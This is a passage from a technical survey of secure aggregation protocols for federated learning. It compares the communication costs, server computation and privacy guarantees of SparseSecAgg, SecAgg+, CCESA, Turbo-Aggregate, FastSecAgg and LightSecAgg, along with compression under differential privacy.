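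SparseSecAgg used 7.8 times less total traffic to reach 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is far below what good classifiers achieve. Training was only 1.13 times faster, partly because the server's computation still grew with the square of the number of clients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, traffic fell by a factor of 17.9 when clients had similar data. Smaller messages account for a factor of about 8, so the sparse run must also have needed fewer than half as many rounds.

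The saving reduces privacy, because fewer clients contribute at each position. If a fraction θ of clients drop out and a fraction γ collude, Ergün and colleagues put the number of honest clients behind each position at

$$(1-e^{-\alpha})(1-\theta)(1-\gamma)N.$$

In the example round with α = 0.1, 10% dropouts and half of the clients colluding, this gives 44 clients instead of 461.

The paper reports that only 0.07% of parameters had a single honest sender with α = 0.2 and 100 clients, but the protocol's equations imply much weaker protection, because this count leaves out other ways the server can learn about clients' entries. About 95% of the entries a client sends carry the pairwise mask of just one partner. As in SecAgg, the server recovers the second mask of every client that finishes. It can then read the entry if the partner colludes, or if the partner drops out and the server recovers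 the pairwise mask as part of the protocol. With half of the clients colluding, the server could read about 49% of an honest client's entries. With no collusion and 10% dropouts, it could read about 10%. Even if both partners are honest and finish, the server can look for two messages whose masks cancel and learn the sum of the two clients' entries.

Prasad and colleagues use a simpler rule that avoids the problem. The server announces one random seed per round, and all clients use it to select the same positions. Every client then sends a value for each selected position, with all its pairwise masks applied, and nobody has to send a list of positions. The drawback is that the server receives no updates for the unselected parameters in that round.

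In their method for quantization, the server uses public data to set a scale for each layer of the model, and all clients use that scale. An 8-bit value then needs 18 bits in a round of 1,024 clients to keep the sum from overflowing. A narrower modulus saves more bits but lets some sums overflow, which made accuracy drop sharply at high compression in their experiments. Selecting positions at random gave better results at the same message size.

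Prasad and colleagues got their largest savings, 30- to 40-fold compared with 32-bit updates at equal accuracy, from product quantization. A client splits its update into short blocks and replaces each block with the number of the closest entry in a shared codebook. With blocks of eight parameters and 32 codebook entries, this takes 5 bits per block, or 0.625 bits per parameter. Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't work here because it adds the clients' values, and the sum of two entry numbers is meaningless. Instead, an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment, decrypts the entry numbers and counts how often each one occurs. The server receives only the counts. Prasad and colleagues simulated this on three datasets, one each of face photographs, tweets and handwritten characters, with 3,550 to 59,400 clients per dataset. *FedMPQ* (2024) later added the previous round's updates to the public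 data used for compression.

For the example round, these methods give the following upload sizes, without keys and shares:

| Method | Upload per client | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg, 16-bit values | 3.41 MB | – |
| 8-bit values | 2.36 MB | Coarser rounding |
| Pairwise random positions, α = 0.1 | 455 kB | Partners can expose entries |
| Shared random positions, 10% | 341 kB | 90% of parameters get no update that round |
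| Product quantization | 82 kB | Clients must trust an enclave |

The largest entries are more useful for training than entries at random positions, and researchers have kept looking for a private way to send them. *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Tang and Zhu, 2026) describes a scheme that hides both values and positions with random masks and permutations, and tolerates dropouts and collusion. In their experiments, accuracy stayed close to that of full updates when clients sent only 1% of entries. However, the scheme moves the communication that grows with update length into an offline phase, so the small online messages are only part of the total traffic.

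### Differential privacy and noise from many clients

Differential privacy limits what the sum reveals about any one client by adding random noise. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one user's records,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

With a small ε, the results look almost the same whether or not a given person took part. The δ allows for a small probability that this guarantee fails.

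If the server added the noise, it would first see the exact sum. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021), each client instead adds a little noise before masking its update. The noise is drawn from a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers, so it works with modular arithmetic. In the example round, each client's noise needs only 1/32 of the spread required in the total, because the variances of 1,024 independent contributions add. That is too little to protect a single update, but the server never sees one unmasked. If half of the clients might collude and subtract their own noise, every client has to increase the spread of its noise by about 41%.

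Adding noise for privacy initially made messages longer, because a stronger privacy guarantee requires more noise, and more noise requires a larger modulus. The 2021 method needs on the order of d log(d/ε²) bits per client, where d is the number of parameters and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a language model, it needs about 16 bits per parameter.

### Why stronger privacy can need fewer bits

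*The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2022) showed that the number of bits each client needs to send can instead fall as privacy gets stronger. The noise added for privacy hides fine details of the sum, so clients don't need to send them.

In this method, each client multiplies its update by the same random matrix, which compresses d numbers into m. The multiplication adds each entry of the update, with a random sign, to a few of the m totals. This is linear, so the sum of the compressed updates is the compressed form of their sum. The clients add noise and masks to the m numbers, and the server uses the transposed matrix to estimate the full-length average.

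If every update has length at most c, compression adds a squared error of order c²d/m to the average. The noise needed for privacy adds an error of order c²d/(N²ε²), even if a trusted server adds it. The two errors are of the same order when m is about N²ε². Sending more numbers than this improves the result by at most a constant factor. Provided that N²ε² is no larger than d, the theorem gives a cost of

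$$O(N^2\varepsilon^2\log N)\ \text{bits per client.}$$

Chen and colleagues also proved that clients cannot do much better. With secure aggregation, the server receives a sum modulo some number, which has no more bits than one client's message. If each client sends b bits, the server has to reconstruct the average from b bits, however many clients took part. Any unbiased way of compressing a vector of length c into b bits has a squared error of at least order c²d/b, so matching the error of a trusted server requires at least order min(N²ε², d) bits. The bound is restricted to unbiased methods because, with this much noise, always answering zero can have a smaller squared error than an unbiased estimate, although it is useless for training.

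A server that sees each compressed message separately receives N times as many bits in total as one that sees only their sum. *Privacy Amplification via Compression* (2023) shows that about Nε² bits per client are enough when the server sees the messages separately, apart from logarithmic factors. Hiding the individual messages thus multiplies the number of bits each client must send by roughly N.

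Experiments supported the theory. Chen and colleagues trained a next-word model with about four million parameters on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with 1,000 clients per round. They counted a compression level as acceptable if accuracy fell by no more than 4% of its original value. They could compress updates about fourfold without noise and tenfold with their strongest acceptable noise setting. At that setting, clients sent 1.2 bits per parameter and the model reached 20.74% accuracy, compared with 21.21% at 10 bits per parameter without the matrix. Rounding alone needed at least 10 bits to keep the sum from overflowing. They give a more cautious figure of 1.78 bits in the abstract of the published version.

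Training a smaller model also makes updates smaller. In a test on handwritten characters, however, a network of about 200,000 parameters was more than five percentage points less accurate than a network of about a million parameters whose updates were compressed to a similar size.

The choice of compression method matters more when noise is added. A client can send a random fraction γ of its entries and scale them up to keep the average correct, but this also increases the influence a single client can have. According to *PREAMBLE* (2025), the noise then grows by a factor of 1/γ, or tenfold if clients send a tenth of their entries. The random matrix used by Chen and colleagues avoids this increase because it nearly preserves the length of each update.

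In the example round, N² and d both equal 2^20, so the bound gives ε²d values to send, where ε is the privacy budget for one round. Chen and colleagues approximate ε as the budget for the whole training run divided by the square root of the number of rounds. With a total budget of 10 over 1,500 rounds, ε is about 0.26 and each client sends about 70,000 values instead of a million. At 12 bits each, they take up 105 kB. This is only a rough estimate, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant factors.

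Halving the privacy budget cuts the number of values to about 17,500, but the added noise makes the average less accurate. The saving disappears at ε = 1 per round. It also disappears if the budget stays at 0.26 per round and the number of clients rises to about 4,000, because a larger group needs less noise per client, so more detail is worth sending. With 1,024 clients, the compressed update is less than half the size of SecAgg's 229 kB of keys and shares.

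## From 2020: fewer partners for each client

Compression leaves SecAgg's keys and shares at 229 kB per client, because each client still exchanges them with all 1,023 others. In 2020 James Bell, K. A. Bonawitz and colleagues showed in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* that each client needs only a small random set of partners. Their protocol, SecAgg+, greatly reduces the key traffic and the server's work, but its privacy guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty.

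### SecAgg on a sparse graph

In SecAgg, every pair of clients exchanges keys, which makes 523,776 pairs in the example round. In SecAgg+, each client exchanges keys with only k others, where k grows with the logarithm of the number of clients.

The rest of the protocol barely changes. Each client sets up pairwise masks with only its k partners and gives its secret shares only to them. All the masks still cancel in one total, so the server obtains a single sum, whereas Google's 2019 system split clients into separate groups and produced a sum for each.

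If the server is honest-but-curious, it can build the graph itself. *FED-$\chi^2$* (2021), a protocol for private correlation tests that uses SecAgg+, describes the method. In effect, the server places the clients around a circle in random order and connects each one to the k/2 nearest clients on either side. The random order makes Alice's partners a random sample of the other clients.

### Keeping honest clients connected

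Only masks that two honest, surviving clients share protect anyone, because the server can learn all the others.

Suppose Alice's update is 2, Bob's is 5, and they share the mask 7, with all arithmetic modulo 10. All their other partners collude with the server. After removing the masks it knows, the server has 2 + 7 = 9 from Alice and 5 − 7 = 8 from Bob. Neither number reveals an update on its own, but adding them gives 17, which is 7 modulo 10. The server has therefore learned the sum of Alice's and Bob's updates, when it should have learned only the sum over all honest clients.

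The same thing happens whenever the honest survivors fall into groups with no lines between them. If they stay connected, any smaller set of them has at least one line to a survivor outside it, and the mask on that line stays in the set's total. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020) prove that staying connected is enough for privacy. They also show that a disconnected graph leaks nothing if every group contains a mask the server cannot recover, but then the round fails.

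Connectivity is easy to achieve, because colluders and dropouts would have to fill two separate stretches of k/2 adjacent seats to cut the circle in two. If each client has 180 partners, half of the clients collude and another tenth drop out, the chance that they fill a given stretch of 90 seats is below 10⁻¹⁹.

### Choosing the number of partners

Secret sharing needs more partners per client than connectivity does. Let t be the number of shares needed to recover a client's secrets. If t or more of Alice's partners are corrupt, they can recover both her private key and her second mask, and the server can read her update. If fewer than t of her partners survive, the server cannot remove her masks and the round fails. So t must be greater than the number of corrupt partners and no greater than the number of surviving ones, for every client at once.

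Because Alice's partners are a random sample drawn without replacement, the number of corrupt ones, X_c, follows a hypergeometric distribution. If a fraction γ of the N clients is corrupt and Alice is honest, then

$$\Pr[X_c=j]=\frac{\binom{\gamma N}{j}\binom{N-1-\gamma N}{k-j}}{\binom{N-1}{k}}.$$

The number of surviving partners, X_s, follows the same kind of distribution, with a fraction δ of clients dropping out. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DisAgg*, use the two tails of these distributions to choose the size of a single committee, and equate that size with the number of partners in SecAgg+. In SecAgg+ every client has its own set of partners, so the failure probabilities add up:

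$$(1-\gamma)N\,\Pr[X_c\ge t]\le 2^{-\sigma},\qquad N\,\Pr[X_s<t]\le 2^{-\eta}.$$

*Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (Stevens, Near and Skalka, 2022) follows SecAgg+ in setting σ to 40 and η to at least 20. With these values, the chance that colluders expose anyone is about one in a trillion, and the chance that too few shares survive is at most about one in a million.

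Suppose 512 clients collude and 102 drop out in the example round. With 180 partners, a client has on average 90 corrupt partners and 162 surviving ones. A threshold of 138 is far enough above 90 and below 162 to meet the two conditions. With 20 partners and a threshold of 15, about 2% of honest clients would have enough corrupt partners to expose them.

The tails shrink exponentially as k grows, so a much larger round needs only a few more partners. For 100,000 clients with the same fractions of colluders and dropouts, 270 partners are enough. The fraction of colluders matters more than the number of clients. If only 5% of the 1,024 clients collude, 40 partners and a threshold of 20 meet both conditions.

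### Little bandwidth saved for long updates, much for short ones

Stevens and colleagues estimate the traffic of SecAgg+ by putting the number of partners in place of N in the key term of the SecAgg formula. For the example round with 10% dropouts, this gives:

| Protocol and colluders | Partners | Keys and shares per client | Expansion factor | Masks the server regenerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
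| SecAgg, half collude | 1,023 | 229 kB | 1.73 | 95,000 |
| SecAgg+, half collude | 180 | 40 kB | 1.64 | 17,500 |
| SecAgg+, 5% collude | 40 | 9 kB | 1.63 | 4,600 |

SecAgg+ removes more than 80% of the key traffic but only about 5% of the total, because every masked number still needs 26 bits. Figures in *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), a paper about checking that clients' inputs stay within bounds, show the same pattern. With 1,000 clients holding 2^18 numbers each, if 5% of the clients are corrupt and 5% drop out, a client sends 705 KB without protection and 1,030 KB under SecAgg+. The masked numbers account for 1,024 KB, so everything else takes about 6 KB. If a third of the clients are corrupt and a third drop out, the total rises only to 1,062 KB.

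The saving is much larger when updates are short. With 1,024 clients and 10,000 numbers per update, the expansion factor falls from 13.1 to 3.6. Compression has a similar effect because it makes updates smaller. A client that compresses its update to 105 kB, as in the estimate based on Chen and colleagues' bound, would transfer 145 kB in total instead of 334 kB.

Very large rounds benefit even more. With 100,000 clients and the original update size, limiting each client to 270 partners reduces the factor from 12.7 to 2.1. With a billion clients, SecAgg would require each client to transfer about 224 GB of keys and shares. According to the SecAgg+ paper, the honest-but-curious version of SecAgg+ can handle a billion clients with the same per-client overhead that SecAgg has for a thousand. Reducing the number of partners does not narrow the modulus, so 16-bit inputs from a billion clients still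 need 46 bits per masked number.

For very short vectors, even a few hundred key exchanges add a lot of traffic relative to the vector's size. Stevens and colleagues put the expansion factor for 100 numbers at roughly the number of partners. Their alternative, SHARD, splits each input into two random parts and adds up each part in different small groups, so no group's total reveals anything about its members' inputs. With 100 million clients, 5% of them corrupt and 5% dropping out, each client communicates with 350 others. SHARD sends shares of the whole vector instead of short seeds, so SecAgg+ needs less traffic for vectors of 100,000 numbers or more.

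### The server's work

For long updates, SecAgg+ saves far more computation than bandwidth. When a client drops out, the server regenerates only the masks that client shared with its partners. In the example round, this cuts the number of masks by a factor of 5.4 if half of the clients collude and by about 20 if 5% do. The number of pairwise masks grows with N log N instead of N², but So and colleagues still consider regenerating them a major bottleneck.

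In ACORN's measurements with 10,000 clients, about a million one-bit values per client and 10% dropouts, the SecAgg+ server needed 1,650 seconds to recover and remove the masks. Bell and colleagues cut this to 10.3 seconds by replacing the pseudorandom masks with lattice-based encryption, in which the server adds up short keys before expanding them. This increases traffic slightly, from 1,030 to 1,111 KB in their example with 1,000 clients.

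### What SecAgg+ gives up

SecAgg protects Alice against every possible set of T colluders, whereas SecAgg+ protects her only if the colluders are not concentrated among her partners. In the example round, SecAgg withstands any 512 colluders, but under SecAgg+, 138 colluders among her partners could expose her. Because partners are selected at random, this is extremely unlikely if the attacker controls a fixed set of clients before the server draws the graph. Even over 1,500 rounds with a new graph each time, the chance that any client is exposed this way is below one in a billion. An attacker who can see the graph before choosing whom to corrupt could expose a client much more easily.

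A malicious server could also choose the graph so that Alice's partners are its accomplices. To prevent this, the version of the protocol that ACORN uses requires the server to commit to the list of public keys before each client picks its own partners at random. A client aborts if the server assigns it far more partners than expected.

In the SecAgg+ paper's stronger threat model, which it calls semi-malicious, the server has to distribute keys honestly but may deviate from the protocol afterwards. With 10,000 clients, 5% of them corrupt and 5% dropping out, each client has to contact 3% of the others, or about 300. The server can then see a client's update only as part of a sum with at least 5,000 others. SecAgg would give the best possible guarantee, a sum over all the roughly 9,000 honest clients that finish. SecAgg+ allows smaller sums because a cheating server can tell clients in different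 parts of the graph different things about who dropped out. Stevens and colleagues point out that accepting a smaller minimum can make the protocol more efficient.

### CCESA: a coin toss for every pair

Choi and colleagues developed a similar protocol, CCESA, at the same time. It uses an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which each pair of clients becomes partners with probability p, independently of all other pairs. Some clients therefore get fewer partners than others, while SecAgg+ gives every client the same number.

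For the example round with 10% dropouts, their formula gives p = 0.31, or about 314 partners per client. Connectivity alone would require about eight. The rest are needed to meet their condition for recovering every client's secrets, which makes the number of partners grow with √(N log N) instead of log N. Keys and shares take about 70 kB per client, for an expansion factor of 1.66.

CCESA thus needs more partners than SecAgg+, although its privacy proof covers a weaker attacker. Choi and colleagues assume the server and all clients are trustworthy, and protect only against an eavesdropper who sees the messages between them. The proof gives no bound on what a server colluding with clients could learn.

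The experiments measured running time and accuracy, not bytes sent. With 500 clients, updates of 10,000 numbers and 10% dropouts, the server took 142 seconds, compared with 330 for SecAgg. In a test with 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, p = 0.25 was enough to match SecAgg's accuracy after 200 rounds, which implies that key traffic was about a quarter of SecAgg's. Because this p is below the theoretical value of 0.31, more rounds may fail, but the server can detect a failed round and keep the previous model.

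### Two partners in a stable network

Two designs from 2024 reduce each client's partners to two, however many clients are in the round. *Boosting Communication Efficiency of Federated Learning's Secure Aggregation* (Nazemi, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2024) describes CESA, and *ACCESS-FL* (Nazemi, Mandalari and colleagues, 2024) describes a related protocol that hides the pairing from the server. Both assume an honest-but-curious server and few dropouts, which might be realistic for banks or hospitals. Both designs omit the second mask and secret sharing, and clients keep the same keys for the whole training run.

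In CESA, each client sends one public key and then one masked model per round, for a total of 101 messages over 100 rounds. The server sends 101 broadcasts. In these published counts, a broadcast is one message even when it carries every client's key. In the example round, with 256-bit keys, each client would download 33 kB of keys once, compared with 229 kB of keys and shares in every SecAgg round. The expansion factor would be 1.625, so using two partners per client instead of the 40 or 180 in SecAgg+ saves almost nothing when updates are long.

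If both of Alice's partners collude, the server can subtract their masks and read her update. If a random half of the clients collude, a quarter of the honest clients would be exposed this way, or about 128 in the example round. The remaining honest clients would be hidden only in groups of three on average. If 5% collude, about two honest clients would be fully exposed.

Without secret shares, a single dropout makes the sum of a CESA round useless, and ACCESS-FL needs extra messages to handle dropouts. If surviving clients revealed the masks they shared with dropped clients, any client whose partners had both dropped out would have no protection. With 10% dropouts in the example round, this would affect about nine of the surviving clients.

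CESA's pairing rule can leak partial sums even without collusion. All clients use the same random offset, and client i pairs with clients i + offset and i − offset, wrapping around at the ends of the list. With 1,024 clients, every even offset splits them into separate rings, and the masks cancel within each ring. An offset of 256, for example, creates 256 rings of four clients each. There are only 510 possible offsets, half of them even, so the server could try them all and look for rings with plausible sums. The paper also describes generating the two masks only once, in the first round. Unless clients derive new masks for each later round, the server can subtract one of a client's uploads from the next to get the exact change in that client's model.

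## 2020 to 2022: coded masks

SecAgg+ reduces the number of masks the server has to regenerate after dropouts, but the server may still have to regenerate as many as 17,500 in the example round. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups tried to avoid this work with coding theory, the mathematics of recovering lost data. LightSecAgg, the protocol they tested most thoroughly, lets the server finish its work much faster than SecAgg does but needs far longer setup messages.

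### Adding up coded data

An erasure code turns U numbers into a longer list of N numbers, so that someone who receives only part of the list can still recover the originals. The code is maximum distance separable (MDS) if any U entries are enough. U is the minimum for any code, because fewer than U numbers cannot determine U unknowns.

A straight line gives a small MDS code. To encode 5 and 4 modulo 11, take the line that has the value 5 at z = 1 and 4 at z = 2, and write down its values at z = 3, 4 and 5. These are 3, 2 and 1. Any two of them fix the line, and the line gives back 5 and 4. For K blocks of data v_1, …, v_K, placed at the points α_1, …, α_K, the line becomes the polynomial

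$$f(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\prod_{j\neq k}\frac{z-\alpha_j}{\alpha_k-\alpha_j}.$$

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (2018) introduced this method, called Lagrange coding, for dividing a calculation among many computers, some of which may be slow, malicious or used to spy on the data. Each computer works on coded data, and the results are points on another polynomial, whose values include the answers for the original data.

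Secure aggregation needs only addition. Suppose a second client encodes 3 and 6 in the same way and gets 9, 1 and 4. Adding the two clients' coded lists entry by entry, modulo 11, gives 1, 3 and 5, which is the code for 8 and 10, the sums of the original data. Whoever holds the coded numbers can therefore add them before sending the result to the server, which then decodes only once.

*Breaking Blockchain's Communication Barrier with Coded Computation* (2022) summarizes how Lagrange coding keeps data private by encoding T uniformly random blocks together with the K blocks of data. The random blocks are needed because a code alone makes every coded number a fixed mixture of the originals, which does not keep them private. Any T coded blocks then reveal nothing about the data, and any K + T are enough to recover all of it. Shamir sharing is the special case K = 1, in which each share is as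 long as the secret. With a larger K, each coded block is 1/K as long as the data.

### Turbo-Aggregate: a running total passed around a ring

*Turbo-Aggregate* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) divides the clients at random into small groups and arranges the groups in a ring. Each group adds its updates to a running total and passes the result to the next group.

A client first adds a mask from the server to its update, to hide the update from the other clients. It then sends each member of the next group a copy of the masked update with a different random vector added. These vectors add up to zero, so the copies average to the masked update, but a few copies alone reveal nothing about it. The client also sends coded versions of the copies, and passes on the running total in both uncoded and coded form.

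The coded versions replace what a missing client should have sent. Suppose each group has three clients, and one client in the second group drops out. The running total lies on a polynomial that three points determine. The two remaining clients each pass two points to the third group, so it has four points and needs only three. In general, a group can lose up to half of its members.

With groups of about log N clients, the total time spent on computing and communicating grows with N log N instead of N². But a client can send more data than under SecAgg, because it sends four full-length vectors to every member of the next group. With groups of ten in the example round, that comes to 40 masked updates, or 136 MB, compared with 3.5 MB under SecAgg. The 102 groups also have to work one after another. A variant called Turbo-Aggregate+ arranges them in a tree, which reduces the number of steps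 to about seven.

So and colleagues tested both versions with up to 200 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers. With 200 clients and 10% dropouts, the ring took 26.8 seconds, including 22.4 for communication. SecAgg took 63.3 seconds, including 8.7 for sending the models. At 50% dropouts, the ring was 5.8 times faster than SecAgg and the tree 40 times faster. These tests used up to 1 Gb/s of bandwidth. At 100 Mb/s, the advantages shrank to 1.9 and 12.1 times, because SecAgg spends most of its time on computation, which a slower connection does not affect.

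Privacy depends on how many colluding clients are randomly assigned to each group. If half of a group's members collude with the server, they hold enough points to reconstruct every update from the previous group. With groups of ten and half of all clients colluding, about 62% of groups would contain enough colluders to do this. If 10% of clients collude, at least one of the 102 groups would contain five or more colluders in about one round in seven.

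The privacy theorem assumes groups larger than the log N clients used in the experiments. If a third of the 1,024 clients collude, its formula gives about 118 clients per group, and each client would have to send 1.6 GB. The paper also proves that with groups of log N clients, the protocol's chance of surviving ordinary dropout rates tends to zero as N grows.

The server can also learn partial sums. Because it knows the masks it handed out, it needs only one colluding client in the third group to learn the first group's total. An extended version prevents this by letting clients choose their own masks and adding up those masks through a second random grouping, which requires more full-length messages.

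### FastSecAgg: faster decoding, lower thresholds

*FastSecAgg* (Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020) has each client split its update into coded shares, encrypt them, and send one to every other client through the server. Each client adds up the shares it receives and sends the result to the server, which decodes the sum of the updates. The protocol uses neither masks nor groups.

The protocol uses a code that is quick to compute. For each block of its update, a client fills a grid with the numbers to be protected, random numbers, and zeros in chosen places. It then applies a fast Fourier transform, which mixes the entries efficiently, and gives each client one entry of the result as its share. The zeros guarantee that the shares satisfy certain equations. In an example with 30 clients, the shares form a grid of five by six in which every row and every column adds up to zero. If only one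 share in a row is missing, the server can calculate it from the others. Filling that gap may leave a column with only one missing share, which the server can then calculate too.

This procedure handles random gaps but not every pattern of gaps. If the four missing shares lie at the corners of a rectangle, each affected row and column has two gaps, and the server cannot fill them. Kadhe and colleagues accept this limitation because phones drop out by accident. A failed recovery ends the round but exposes no one's data. Colluders, however, can choose their positions, so the protocol protects privacy against any set of up to T colluders, even if the attacker picks them while the protocol is running. The random graphs of SecAgg+ do not cover this last case.

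With the paper's example settings, the protocol tolerates collusion by 10% of clients and dropouts of 9.5%. Each block then holds 0.2N numbers, so a client in the example round would send and receive 17 MB of shares each way, about five times the size of a masked update. An MDS code with the same thresholds could fit 0.805N numbers into a block, making the shares a quarter as long. A second version of the protocol, for large rounds, fits 0.225N numbers into a block and tolerates 22.5% colluders and 10% dropouts. These tolerances are still far below SecAgg's.

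The main gain is in the server's computation, which grows with d log N instead of dN². Kadhe and colleagues acknowledge that SecAgg+ sends less data in absolute terms. The shares also contain the update itself, so clients cannot send them until training has finished.

### LightSecAgg: recovering one mask

LightSecAgg encodes the masks instead of the updates, so clients can exchange the coded pieces before or during training. It uses an MDS code and works as follows:

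1. Each client draws a random mask as long as its update and cuts it into U − T pieces. It adds T random pieces of the same length, encodes all U pieces into N coded pieces, and sends one to each client.
2. After training, each client adds its mask to its update and uploads the result.
3. The server announces whose uploads arrived. Each surviving client adds up the coded pieces it holds from those clients and sends the server the total.
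4. From any U of these totals, the server decodes the sum of the masks and subtracts it from the sum of the uploads.

If z_i is client i's mask and n_i stands for its extra random pieces, the coded piece for client j is

$$[\tilde z_i]_j=\big([z_i]_1,\ldots,[z_i]_{U-T},\,[n_i]_{U-T+1},\ldots,[n_i]_U\big)\,W_j,$$

where W_j is column j of a public matrix with U rows and N columns. Any U columns must form an invertible matrix so that the server can decode. The last T rows must have the same property for any T columns, so that the random pieces fully hide what any T colluders receive.

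So and colleagues illustrate the protocol with three clients, of whom one may collude and one may drop out. Here U = 2 and T = 1, so the mask stays in one piece and needs one extra random number. From a mask z and a random number n, each client computes −z + n for Alice, 2z + n for Bob and z + n for Carol. With the updates 2, 5 and 1 from the earlier examples and arithmetic modulo 11, this could give:

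| Client | Update | Mask z | Random n | For Alice | For Bob | For Carol | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Bob | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Carol | 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose Alice drops out before uploading. The server adds Bob's 9 and Carol's 10 and gets 8 modulo 11. Bob adds the pieces he holds from himself and Carol, 5 + 2, and sends 7. Carol sends 1 + 4 = 5. The server subtracts Carol's message from Bob's and gets 2, which is the sum of Bob's and Carol's masks, 4 + 9, modulo 11. It subtracts this from 8 and gets 6, the correct sum of their updates.

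If Alice's upload arrives late, the server cannot remove her mask, because the totals from Bob and Carol do not include her pieces. LightSecAgg therefore needs no second mask. In SecAgg, the server would have to regenerate four masks here: the two Alice shared with Bob and Carol, and Bob's and Carol's second masks.

Zhao and Sun had already proposed recovering one combined mask, but their scheme relies on a trusted key dealer. LightSecAgg needs no dealer, and each client creates its own random numbers.

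The clients cannot save bandwidth by encoding short seeds instead of masks. The server would decode the sum of the seeds, and expanding that sum with an ordinary pseudorandom generator would produce a vector unrelated to the sum of the masks. SecAgg avoids this problem by recovering each seed separately.

### Why T + D must be less than N

As in SecAgg, U must be greater than T, or the colluders could decode a client's mask from their own pieces. If up to D clients may drop out, only N − D are sure to finish, and the server needs U of them. Both conditions together give

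$$T < U \le N-D,$$

and a suitable U exists only if T + D < N. With 512 colluders in the example round, up to 511 clients can drop out, the same limit as in SecAgg.

LightSecAgg guarantees privacy and recovery for every set of clients within these limits, as SecAgg does, but its proof assumes that the server is honest-but-curious. A malicious server could send some clients a list of survivors that includes Alice and others a list that omits her, decode the sum of masks for each list, and subtract one sum from the other to obtain Alice's mask. With 512 colluders and U = 716, each list needs answers from only 204 honest clients, so the 512 honest clients are enough for both lists.

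### What a client sends

In setup, each client sends N − 1 coded pieces, each 1/(U − T) as long as a masked update, and receives as many. It then uploads one masked update and, during recovery, one more short piece. If all lengths are in masked updates, a client sends

$$\frac{N-1}{U-T}+1+\frac{1}{U-T}$$

and receives (N − 1)/(U − T). The table applies these formulas to the example round with 512 colluders, leaving out the short keys that LightSecAgg needs for encryption:

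| Protocol | Dropouts tolerated | Client sends | Client receives | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg, U = 513 | 511 | 3.5 MB | 0.13 MB | 1.73 |
| LightSecAgg, U = 922 | 102 | 11.9 MB | 8.5 MB | 9.7 |
| LightSecAgg, U = 716 | 308 | 20.5 MB | 17.1 MB | 17.9 |
| LightSecAgg, U = 513 | 511 | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 3,328 |

With U = 716, or 70% of the clients, each client sends about as much data as six masked updates and receives as much as five. At the upload speed of 1 MB per second that McMahan's group assumed for phones, sending takes about 20 seconds instead of 3.5. The server must also relay 17.5 GB of coded pieces. Matching SecAgg's full tolerance for dropouts would leave only one piece per mask, and each client would then send as much data as in the original pairwise scheme without seeds.

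Fewer colluders make the pieces shorter, but even if nobody colluded or dropped out, the N pieces would together be as long as the mask. A client would still send about two masked updates' worth of data and receive one. LightSecAgg therefore always uses more bandwidth than SecAgg for updates of this size, but it saves time at the server.

### How much time it saves

So and colleagues ran all three protocols on Amazon cloud machines comparable to smartphones, with up to 200 clients. They set T to half of the clients and made 10%, 30% or 50% drop out at a late stage. The table shows the time each phase took with 200 clients, a network of 1.2 million parameters and a bandwidth of 320 Mb/s. Each cell lists the three dropout rates in order:

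| Protocol | Setup (s) | Upload (s) | Recovery (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightSecAgg | 69.3 / 69.0 / 191.2 | 12.4 / 12.2 / 21.6 | 40.9 / 40.7 / 64.5 |
| SecAgg | 95.6 / 98.6 / 102.6 | 10.7 / 10.9 / 11.0 | 911.4 / 1,499.2 / 2,087.0 |
| SecAgg+ | 67.9 / 68.1 / 69.2 | 10.7 / 10.8 / 10.7 | 379.1 / 436.7 / 495.5 |

When 10% of clients dropped out, recovery with LightSecAgg was 22 times faster than with SecAgg and nine times faster than with SecAgg+. Setup was also faster than with SecAgg, even though, according to the formulas, each LightSecAgg client sent about 24 MB of coded pieces, while each SecAgg client sent and received a total of 45 kB of keys and shares. At this bandwidth, computation and delays evidently mattered more than the amount of data.

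Setup slowed sharply at a 50% dropout rate. For the lower rates, So and colleagues used U = 140, which splits each mask into 40 pieces. At 50% they had to use U = 101, so every coded piece was as long as the mask. A 50% dropout rate is just outside the protocol's guarantee, because with 200 clients and T = 100, at most 99 may drop out.

The fastest setting does not always use the least data. At 10% dropouts, U = 140 was fastest even though U = 180 would have halved the setup traffic, because the server takes longer to decode more pieces.

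Some of LightSecAgg's advantage over SecAgg comes from how slowly SecAgg ran in the comparison. The recovery times imply that SecAgg's server generated 5 to 7 million mask entries per second, while the server in Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 test generated about 50 million. At the 2017 speed, SecAgg's recovery at 10% dropouts would have taken about 90 seconds, still twice as long as LightSecAgg's. Faster hardware might also speed up LightSecAgg's decoding.

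The gain for a whole training round depends on how long training itself takes. So and colleagues report these speedups for four image classifiers, with setup running during training:

| Model | Parameters | Compared with SecAgg | Compared with SecAgg+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7,850 | 8.0× | 2.9× |
| Small convolutional network | 1,206,590 | 12.7× | 4.1× |
| MobileNetV3 | 3,111,462 | 9.5× | 3.3× |
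| EfficientNet-B0 | 5,288,548 | 3.4× | 1.7× |

Aggregation alone was about 13 times faster than with SecAgg and 4 times faster than with SecAgg+ for all four models. EfficientNet-B0 had the smallest overall speedup because training takes up most of its round.

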